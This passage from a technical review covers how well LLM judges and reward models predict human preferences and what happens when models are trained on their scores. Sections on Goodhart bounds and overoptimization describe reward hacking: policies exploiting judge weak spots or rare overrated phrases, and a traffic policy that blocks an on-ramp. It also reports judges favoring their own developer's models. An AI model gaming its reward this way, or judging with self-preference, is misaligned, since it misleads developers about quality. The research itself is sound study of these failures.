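| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
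| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The best trained model scored 38 points higher than the untrained model, which means that users would prefer the trained model about 55% of the time. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points. Four of the nine trained models scored no higher than the untrained one, and only the top four were clearly better.

Accuracy on single votes was the best predictor of the Arena score. The correlation between the two, calculated from the table, is 0.71, compared with −0.05 between ranking correlation and the Arena score. Skywork-Gemma had the best ranking correlation of the nine, but the model trained with it did not improve.

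Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy did better because it measures preferences pair by pair, while a ranking combines many of them. Another difference is that ranking models requires a judge to detect how one model's answers generally differ from another's, while building training pairs requires it to choose among 16 answers from the same model, where those differences are absent. Hu and colleagues' image judges likewise agreed with people less often when both pictures came from the same generator.

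A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the Arena scores better than its average did. Frick and colleagues split the votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts, and put the scores in each category on a common scale. For nearly every measure, the correlation with the Arena scores rose as they gave more weight to each reward model's lowest categories. For accuracy it reached 0.80, a small improvement on the paper's overall figure of 0.77. They suggest that a model can exploit any weak area of its reward model during training. DPO limits that risk, although picking the top answer out of 16 still favors answers that the reward model overrates.

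Nine reward models are very few for these conclusions. A correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and one of −0.05 with anything from about −0.7 to 0.6. The result also depends heavily on the two related Athene models, which Frick had helped to develop. Without them, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score falls to 0.28. The experiment used only one base model and DPO, and most of the training prompts came from the same pool of Arena conversations as the test votes. Accuracy on a less similar test would probably have predicted the results less well. Scores on RewardBench, the older benchmark, were negatively correlated with the results.

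Later checks gave mixed results. In figures from *RewardBench 2* (2025) for eight strong reward models, accuracy on Frick and colleagues' human votes has a correlation of 0.78 with best-of-n results but only 0.34 with results after reinforcement learning, which spanned just 1.2 points. *R-Align* (2026) reports that accuracy predicted training results weakly, while a score that also checked the judge's reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with them on one benchmark. Ma and colleagues found Spearman correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n and 0.37 with reinforcement learning for their own benchmark, and lower ones for two others. Item-level accuracy therefore seems more useful than ranking correlation for choosing a reward model, but it is an unreliable guide.

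### When a judge's ranking is right

The best system-level result so far comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Arena's *autoeval scores* describes a reward model trained on millions of its users' votes. To test it, the company trained a version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and had it score models released later. The correlation between these scores and the ranking from live votes was above 0.98.

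A judge can reach a correlation that high and still fail to separate the best models. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on search systems, points out that adding very good and very bad systems to a test raises the correlation even if the judge can't tell the top contenders apart. LMSYS (2024), the group then behind Chatbot Arena, reported that MT-Bench's ranking of 20 leading models had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena's, but that its scores separated only 22.6% of the pairs of models with 95% confidence. LMSYS's own new benchmark, which used 1,000 prompts per model compared with MT-Bench's 160, had a similar correlation, 0.94, but separated 87.4% of the pairs.

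Arena therefore also tested pairs of models. Its reward model picked the better one more than 90% of the time when the true gap was over 10 points, and every time when the gap was over 15 points. People prefer the better model only about 51.4% of the time at a 10-point gap, so this is a very sensitive test. The reward model learned from the same kind of voters whose ranking it predicts, which gives it an advantage.

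LLM judges without that training do less well. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five of them judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, each in both orders. The researchers had predicted that the judges would have low kappas with single human votes but a median Kendall correlation above 0.8 with the human ranking. The kappas were low, but the median correlation was only 0.67. The table shows how many of the 36 pairs of models each judge put in the wrong order. In 23 of those pairs, people preferred one model by at least 60 to 40, and the last column shows for how many of these up to 100 verdicts did not reliably give the human result.

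| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Pairs in the wrong order | Human result not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 16 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 4 | 3 |

The kappas understate agreement, because verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped counted as ties, and the human votes included no ties. Some of the apparent ranking errors may also be errors in the human ranking, which had only about 120 votes per pair.

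Flash-Lite and Haiku needed only 25 verdicts per pair to get 22 of the 23 clear pairs right, while eight of them took 50 or more human votes. The two judges' verdicts were therefore less noisy than single human votes, despite kappas of 0.30 or less. Bias held back the other three judges. Opus and Sonnet favored models from their own developer, Anthropic, and placed Claude Opus 4 fourth, while people placed it seventh. Luna favored Anthropic's models even more strongly, but it ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its performance. The larger models may also have been right where voters were wrong, since the votes record only what users preferred.

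Self-preference seems to be common among LLM judges. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those same responses. On creative work, the rankings of models can be poor for every judge. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that the Spearman correlation between judges' rankings and human panels' rankings was typically 0.35 or less.

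### Juries of several judges

One way to reduce a single judge's bias is to let several judges vote, as a jury. This helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a jury is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The jury is equivalent to k independent judges when φ is 0 and to one judge when φ is 1.

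*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models labeled 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, each of which 100 people had already labeled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. Models from different developers shared nearly as many errors as models from the same developer.

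Unanimity was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02%. Some of those errors may be on pairs where people were divided, but even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

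Kohli's jury was right on 72.0% of the MNLI pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best member beat the jury by 2.5 to 6.5 points. This comparison favors the best member, because Kohli used the human labels to identify it. A developer without human labels could easily pick a worse judge.

A jury's effective number of independent judges (n_eff) measures how much averaging reduces noise, so a jury with a high n_eff can still be inaccurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested a jury of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gave the jury an n_eff of 1.4, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A jury of five small open models, each run with two different prompts, had an n_eff of 3.8 and was right 60.3% of the time, with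 tied votes counted as errors. On a set of safety comparisons, where the strong models were less accurate, a jury that mixed strong and small models did best, with 71.3% accuracy.

When judges share errors, a difference between two models also looks more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, a developer has 1,000 votes but only 100 independent pairs. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples from one part of RewardBench and tested whether one side was significantly better. In 28% of the samples, the result was significant when they treated every vote as independent but not when they treated each pair as one observation. The figure was 22% for factual questions and at most 2% for mathematics.

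Researchers at Amazon try to correct for shared errors when they count the votes. The method comes from Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. For a yes/no question, with J = 1 for a "yes" vote and J = 0 for a "no", they estimate

log-odds of "yes" = b + Σ a_j J_j + Σ w_jk J_j J_k

The last sum runs over pairs of judges. A weighted majority vote has only the first two terms, where a_j is the weight of judge j. The pair term w_jk is negative if judges j and k are more strongly inclined to say "yes" together when the right answer is "no" than when it is "yes", so their joint "yes" counts for less than the sum of their separate votes.

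The method estimates these numbers without human labels. It first uses the votes to estimate the right answer to each question. It then estimates how reliable each judge is and which judges tend to vote together, uses those estimates to improve its answers, and repeats. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, from August 2026, gives results for ten judges.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Correcting for shared errors |
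|---|---|---|---|
| Is a passage relevant to a question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

These are large gains, but neither account compares the method with the best single judge, which Kohli's jury failed to beat. Kohli also tried weighting judges by the correlations between their errors. This closed 21% of the gap between the jury and an ideal independent jury on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority on another dataset. Amazon's method needs at least several hundred questions to learn from. It also can't detect a mistake that all the judges share, because the votes look the same as when they are all right.

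Picking a different jury for each item, as in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), did better than using a fixed jury or the best single judge.

For rankings of models, a second judge is mainly useful for exposing a bad one. When Han and Kim required Haiku and Luna to agree, the two judges got 7 of 8 conclusions right, compared with 7 of 14 for Luna alone, but the other 15 comparisons had no result. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree changed nothing, because both were right on the same 22 of 23 pairs and wrong on the other. A developer with only the judges' verdicts couldn't tell which situation applied.

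### Which level matters for which use

To rank finished models, a developer needs to know how closely the judge's rankings match human rankings on models about as close in quality as those being compared. The judge's accuracy on single answers mostly determines how many comparisons the developer needs. It is more important to check whether the judge's errors favor one model, which requires some human labels for each model.

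For filtering, best-of-n and training, the judge has to choose among individual answers, often several from one model to the same prompt. Item-level accuracy on such answers is therefore the relevant measure, including accuracy on the category of prompts where the judge does worst. A ranking correlation of 0.95 does not guarantee this accuracy, as Skywork-Gemma's result shows. Item-level agreement matters even more when a judge decides whether to block a single unsafe answer, because a mistake is not averaged out across other answers.

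Comparing two versions of the same model is harder to classify. The versions usually have a similar style, so the judge's bias toward that style largely cancels, but they may differ so little in quality that the test needs thousands of comparisons. The bias does not cancel if the developer trained the newer version on the same judge's scores, because training will have moved that version toward whatever the judge overrates.

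## What a correlation does and does not imply about training on the score

Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with human ratings on a sample of a model's answers. A developer might still train on the scores, reasoning that the judge is noisy but usually points in the right direction. If training raises the score, people's approval should rise too, only by less:

gain in approval ≈ r × gain in score

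Here r is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations of the original answers. The formula holds in a simple case, but training tends to break its assumptions. If they hold, a weak correlation wastes effort but does no harm.

### When the formula holds

An answer's quality here means the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of people. Suppose the scores and quality of a model's answers to a prompt are jointly normal with correlation r. Answers that score s standard deviations above the mean are then r × s standard deviations above the mean in quality, on average. In best-of-16, which keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers, the top score averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen answer's quality is therefore, on average, 0.53 standard deviations above the mean if r is 0.3, and 1.06 if r is 0.6.

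A developer can make up for a weak judge by drawing more answers. Best-of-4 with a judge at r = 0.6 gains 0.62, and matching that gain with a judge at r = 0.3 takes about 31 answers. Drawing more answers always helps, but each additional answer adds less.

Even here, the score rises more than quality does, by a factor of 3.3 at r = 0.3, because the highest-scoring answers tend to be ones the judge overrated. This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, in which raising the score still improves quality but the score no longer measures quality fairly.

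The correlation in the formula is the one among answers to the same prompt. Suppose differences in how easy the prompts are account for half the variance in quality, and a judge's score reflects only how easy the prompt is. Its correlation with quality across all prompts is 0.71, but best-of-16 does not improve quality, because the judge gives every answer to a prompt the same score.

A low correlation is less worrying when noisy human labels cause it. Suppose single human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.25, and the judge's correlation with them is 0.3. The formula predicts a best-of-16 gain of 0.3 × 1.77 × 1, or 0.53 points. Correcting for the noise raises the correlation to 0.6 but also shrinks the standard deviation of quality to 0.5 points, so the predicted gain is still 0.53 points.

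### Training changes the answers

A correlation is measured on a particular set of answers, and training changes the answers a policy writes. For example, a judge that favors longer answers might agree with people when answers run from 50 to 300 words, because the longer ones are more complete. Training on that judge's score could then push a policy to write 2,000 words where people wanted 300.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from simulated traffic, where a policy controls a few of the cars near a highway on-ramp. The real goal is short commutes, and the proxy reward is average speed. The two are correlated when the cars drive roughly as people do. But a policy trained only on speed permanently stopped a car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind it never arrived. Its true reward was −57,400, compared with −2,300 for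 the starting policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of correlation. They call a score an "r-correlated proxy" if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on behavior produced by the starting policy, which for a chatbot means its answers before training on the score. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. The definition excludes scores that were unrelated to the goal from the start. It is also narrower than over-optimization, which can begin while the answers are still better than they were before training.

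### Small average errors, large mistakes

A judge can be accurate on almost every answer and still be dangerous to optimize. Suppose its scores follow the normal pattern with r = 0.6, except that one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that gets a score 20 standard deviations above average, regardless of the answer's quality. This flaw lowers the correlation only to 0.59, and a test on 1,000 answers would include no answer with the phrase about 90% of the time.

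| Answers drawn | Chance that a flawed answer wins | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00 |

Few developers sample 10,000 answers to a prompt, but reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because once the policy happens to produce the phrase, the optimizer makes it more likely.

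Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this problem. They measure a judge's error by ε², its average squared error on answers from the starting policy. They also use a coverage number, C, which is large when the starting policy rarely writes the answers a better policy would give. If the better policy always gives one ideal answer, C is 1 divided by the starting policy's probability of writing it. Whatever method a developer uses to choose answers, there is some judge with error ε² for which the method falls short of the better policy by at least

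¼ × √(C × ε²)

Suppose the ideal answer appears once in 100 attempts, so C is 100, and the judge's typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the shortfall is then at least 0.25. A judge whose errors are spread evenly could do much better, but a developer can't tell from the average error which kind of judge they have.

Requiring a low squared error instead of a high correlation doesn't avoid the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance in true reward, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. Both are averages over the starting policy's answers, so neither gives much weight to answers the starting policy almost never writes.

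### Errors with heavy tails

The flawed phrase always earned the same score, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with no upper limit. In that paper, the score is U = V + X, where V is quality and X is the judge's error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Extreme errors are then rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

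The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy is the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

where p₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of writing answer y and p(y) is the trained policy's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the score is heavy-tailed. For any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If quality itself is light-tailed, its average stays close to where it started. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

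A policy can raise its average score by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, for t of 1 or more. A score above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this probability to one in 1,000, and otherwise behaves as before, increases its average score by about 1.5, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.013. If the scores were normally distributed with the same spread, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 1.5. People would see no improvement in 999 of every 1,000 answers, and if the extreme scores are errors, the higher average doesn't reflect better answers.

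Light-tailed errors are much safer if they are independent of quality. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). Because the score U is the sum of quality V and error X, e^(U/β) equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the error term doesn't affect how strongly the policy favors quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality then rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit.

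They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model, but it was unclear whether its scores on random token strings were heavy-tailed. A search for text with an extremely high score found nothing that would make the strategy worthwhile. Using the best result 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These are old models, the search covered a tiny part of all possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove light-tailed errors. An LLM judge's scores on a five-point scale can't be heavy-tailed, but the judge can still give a bad answer a 5.

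### Errors that depend on quality

If errors are usually light-tailed, something else must explain over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality, and one of their examples shows how much this matters. In it, quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores an answer without error if its quality is above 1 or below -1. It adds a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 to the score of every other answer. This example could represent a judge that recognizes excellent and terrible answers but easily misjudges mediocre ones.

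This judge's correlation with quality is 0.52, better than many of the judges in earlier sections. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Being more selective still makes the results worse, at least over this range:

| Keep answers that score above | Share kept | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.32 |

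For a cutoff of 4, the simple formula predicts an average quality above 1.07. The actual average is much lower because an answer that scores over 4 is almost always a mediocre one with a large error. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches 0 at extreme cutoffs. Direct calculation gives 1 instead, because the best of the mediocre answers can pass with a slightly smaller error. Their point still holds, because quality would keep rising if the errors were independent.

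### A guaranteed minimum

None of these examples means that training on a weak judge must fail. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward that holds for any pattern of errors. It depends on r, the gain in score, and how far the policy has moved. They measure the last of these by the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ ( p(y) − p₀(y) )² / p₀(y)

The derivation is short. Rescale quality, Z, and the score, S, so that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the starting policy. Let D = S − rZ. Under the starting policy, D has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r², which is 1 − r². If training raises the average score by G_S and average quality by G, the average of D becomes G_S − rG. Since D started with a mean of 0,

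G_S − rG = Σ ( p(y) − p₀(y) ) D(y)

Dividing the first factor by √p₀(y) and multiplying the second by it leaves the sum unchanged. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products, then gives

G_S − rG ≤ √( (1 − r²) χ² )

and therefore

G ≥ (1/r) × [ G_S − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

which is the bound in the paper. For a score gain of 1 and a χ² of 2, the minimum is −0.74 when r is 0.4 and 0.43 when r is 0.9. With the stronger judge, quality must have improved. With the weaker one, it may well have improved too, but the correlation can't rule out a substantial loss.

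The bound is positive only if r² is greater than 1 − G_S²/χ², which in this example requires r above 0.71. Because G_S can never exceed √χ², the guaranteed gain is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², or 0.30 in the example with r = 0.4. This limit falls as r falls, so the 1/r at the front of the bound does not mean that worse judges guarantee larger gains.

When r is low, the bound recommends staying closer to the starting policy. The developer should maximize

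average score − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores before training. The penalty's weight is 0.44σ for r = 0.9 and 0.92σ for r = 0.4. If no policy makes the bound positive, the starting policy is the only one with a guarantee of doing no harm.

Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² to KL because it much more heavily penalizes making answers common when they were rare under the starting policy. If the starting policy writes an answer once in a million attempts and the trained policy writes it 1% of the time, this adds about 100 to χ² but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, where the KL divergence was 0.013, χ² is about 1,000. Huang and colleagues use a χ² penalty to choose among sampled answers, and prove that their method, unlike best-of-n, doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows.

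In the one language-model test by Laidlaw and colleagues, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the training scores, and one with 8 billion stood in for human judgment. Training without a penalty lowered the larger model's average score from 16.4 to 9.2. Training with the best KL penalty instead raised it to 16.8, and the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.9, so χ² had only a small advantage over KL on average. But χ² was more consistent across runs. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained policies' answers with the starting policy's, the five χ² runs won 52% to 54% of the time, while one of the five KL runs won only 12%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty weights using the larger model's scores, which a developer without a trusted judge couldn't do.

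### Training for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng tighten the bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (April 2026). They train the policy to maximize its worst-case performance over all possible true rewards that have correlation r with the score.

The improvement comes from splitting quality into two parts. One part is r × S, which rises by exactly r × G_S. The other is unrelated to the score under the starting policy and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). In the worst case, training lowers that part as much as the policy's movement allows. But some of the movement has already gone into raising the score, so only χ² − G_S² is left:

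G ≥ r × G_S − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G_S²)

With a score gain of 1 and a χ² of 2, the minimum is −0.52 for r = 0.4 and 0.46 for r = 0.9. Both are higher than the earlier figures, so the new bound limits the possible damage more tightly. But the two bounds become positive at the same value of r, so the new one does not show that any additional judges are safe.

Applying both bounds to best-of-16 shows how much the first calculation depended on the normal distribution. If no scores tie, χ² for best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or 7.26 for 16 answers.

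| r | Gain if scores and quality are normal | Minimum, original bound | Minimum, robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.53 | −2.68 | −1.41 |
| 0.6 | 1.06 | −0.65 | −0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.59 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The correlation alone guarantees that training on the score will improve answers only if it is above about 0.76. The worst case is a judge whose scores follow quality over most of the range but whose highest scores go to bad answers. A developer can check for this by asking people to rate the top-scoring answers, which is far more informative than rating another random sample.

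The robust method also responds more strongly to a weak correlation. Its penalty is weighted by √(1 − r²)/r relative to the score, which is 0.48 for r = 0.9 and 2.29 for r = 0.4. This caution can reduce performance somewhat. In a language-model test like the earlier one, the robust policy scored 16.3 on the larger reward model, compared with 16.5 for the earlier method and 16.0 for the starting policy. In simulated pandemic control, the robust policy did better than the starting policy, while the earlier method did worse than the starting policy.

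Developers need an estimate of r to use either method. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring it on a sample with trusted labels and using the lower end of the confidence interval. A correlation of 0.4 on 100 answers has a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.55, so the cautious estimate would be 0.22. But assuming too low a correlation can also make the policy worse. In a simulation of a robot that waters tomatoes, the starting policy's true reward was 6.0. Training with an assumed r of 0.4 raised it to 8.2, but assuming either 0.1 or 0.9 lowered it below 0.5.

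Another option is to improve the score itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) trains a policy on a flawed proxy reward and collects preferences between its behavior and a reference policy's. It then learns a correction that mainly lowers the proxy reward where it was too high, and repeats the process. This focuses human labeling on errors that training has exposed. The method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, although the tests used simulated control tasks and simulated preferences instead of chatbots and people.

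### An accurate judge can teach slowly

Even a judge that ranks every answer correctly can be inefficient to train on if its scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the speed of reinforcement learning depends on how much the scores vary among answers the policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of four answers, listed here from worst to best. Judge A scores them 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. Judge B scores them 0, 0.8, 0.4 and 1, so it gets one of the six pairs wrong. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, the update to each number is

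p(y) × (score of y − average score)

For the best answer, this is 0.000375 with judge A and 0.1125 with judge B, so judge B, though less accurate, pushes the policy toward that answer 300 times as hard.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise either the average score or the average true quality by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as 1/(variance)^(1/3), where the variance is that of the judge's scores under the starting policy. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, as long as the inaccurate judge gives a much higher score to one very good answer. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

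In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with seven scores. ArmoRM, a strong reward model, stood in for true quality. Five of the scores came from reward models trained on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of training answers. The sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved the scores closer together, and the seventh was ArmoRM itself. The table shows four of the seven, with accuracy measured on the policy's own answers.

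| Score used for training | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned reward models beat training on ArmoRM directly. Across the six scores other than ArmoRM, the gain in true quality after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed version, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy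 mattered more in longer training, where quality leveled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

Rescaling would work for judge A, because multiplying its scores by 300 makes its updates as large as judge B's. But if the developer leaves the KL penalty unchanged, the penalty becomes 300 times weaker relative to the scores, so the policy can drift much further.

Whether rescaling works depends on which answers set the scale. Razin and colleagues had already put all seven scores on a common scale, and their variances still differed greatly. Suppose a judge scores gibberish 0 and every sensible answer between 0.99 and 1.01. On a test set that is half gibberish, the standard deviation is about 0.5. Dividing by it only doubles the tiny gaps between sensible answers, so a policy that never writes gibberish would still learn slowly.

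Dividing the scores by the spread among the policy's own answers to each prompt, as the training method GRPO does, fixes that case. But it magnifies all differences, including random ones, so if a judge's scores for equally good answers differ only by noise, the noise becomes a full-strength training signal. Rescaling also doesn't help when an LLM judge gives every answer a 4 out of 5, or an image scorer gives every picture its maximum, because there is no difference to magnify.

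The spread of scores also depends on the language model being trained, so the same reward model can suit one language model and not another. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied by language model. The reward model with the widest spread produced the largest gains in its own score every time, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to true quality.

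## Experiments that trained models on judges of known accuracy

The bounds in the previous section describe the worst case. To find out what usually happens, researchers have measured the accuracy of several judges, optimized a model for each judge's scores and compared the resulting models. Having people rate the output of every optimized model would be expensive, so most of these experiments use another model as the rater.

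### A reward model in place of human raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimized a GPT-3 model for the smaller models' scores and tracked the true score. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose, leveled off and fell.

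They measured how far the policy had moved by d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the true score R, counted from the starting policy:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the judge's errors overtake the gain. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, it peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers per prompt, falls to 0.81 with 10,000, and returns to zero at about 24 million. Halving β to 0.125 would double the peak score and move the peak to about 24 million answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79.

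Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so people could optimize for their scores longer before quality fell. With fewer than about 2,000 labeled pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different pairs helped, but going through the same 2,000 pairs four times didn't.

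A larger policy gained less because it started better, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping early, since it didn't improve the true score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Collecting new labels during training should help more, although they derived this from the formula and did not test it. If α and β stay the same in each round, splitting the training into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the true score.

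If the reward model's errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, they could not have made the true score fall. Gao and colleagues suspect it fell because the policy's answers became unlike those the reward model was trained on.

DPO also leads to over-optimization, even though its training pairs are fixed in advance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true score. A correction for answer length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

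### More labels and noisier labels

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the simulated human, and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of labeled pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score that best-of-n reached with each judge.

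The peak grew in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% when the data grows 500-fold, from 600 pairs to 300,000. For the smallest judge, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Using log M without the square root accounted for 99.0%, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain in true quality, assuming that the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

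gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. When labels are scarce, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit. Once labels are plentiful, doubling the number of labels justifies only about 0.7 more KL.

The researchers then added random errors to the labels, with more errors on pairs of similar quality, so that 33.6% of the labels contradicted the true scores. The same formula still explained about 95% of the variation. That is encouraging for developers with careless raters, but the result concerns the shape of the curve, and noisy labels can still lower its peak. Because the errors were random, the result also doesn't cover biases that all the raters share.

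### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a judge's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing for its scores. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect judges, which gave 90 combinations. They optimized for each reward model's scores both by best-of-1,280 sampling and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

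They compared the gain from each judge with the gain from using the true scores directly:

share of possible gain = (true score with the judge − starting score) / (true score with the truth − starting score)

If optimizing for the true scores raises quality by 2 points and optimizing for a judge's scores raises it by 1.2, the share is 0.6. A negative share means that optimizing for the judge's scores made the answers worse.

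Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. An appendix gives 0.48 for what seems to be the same reinforcement-learning setup, so the 0.61 is uncertain. The 90 combinations come from only ten models, so they are far from independent.

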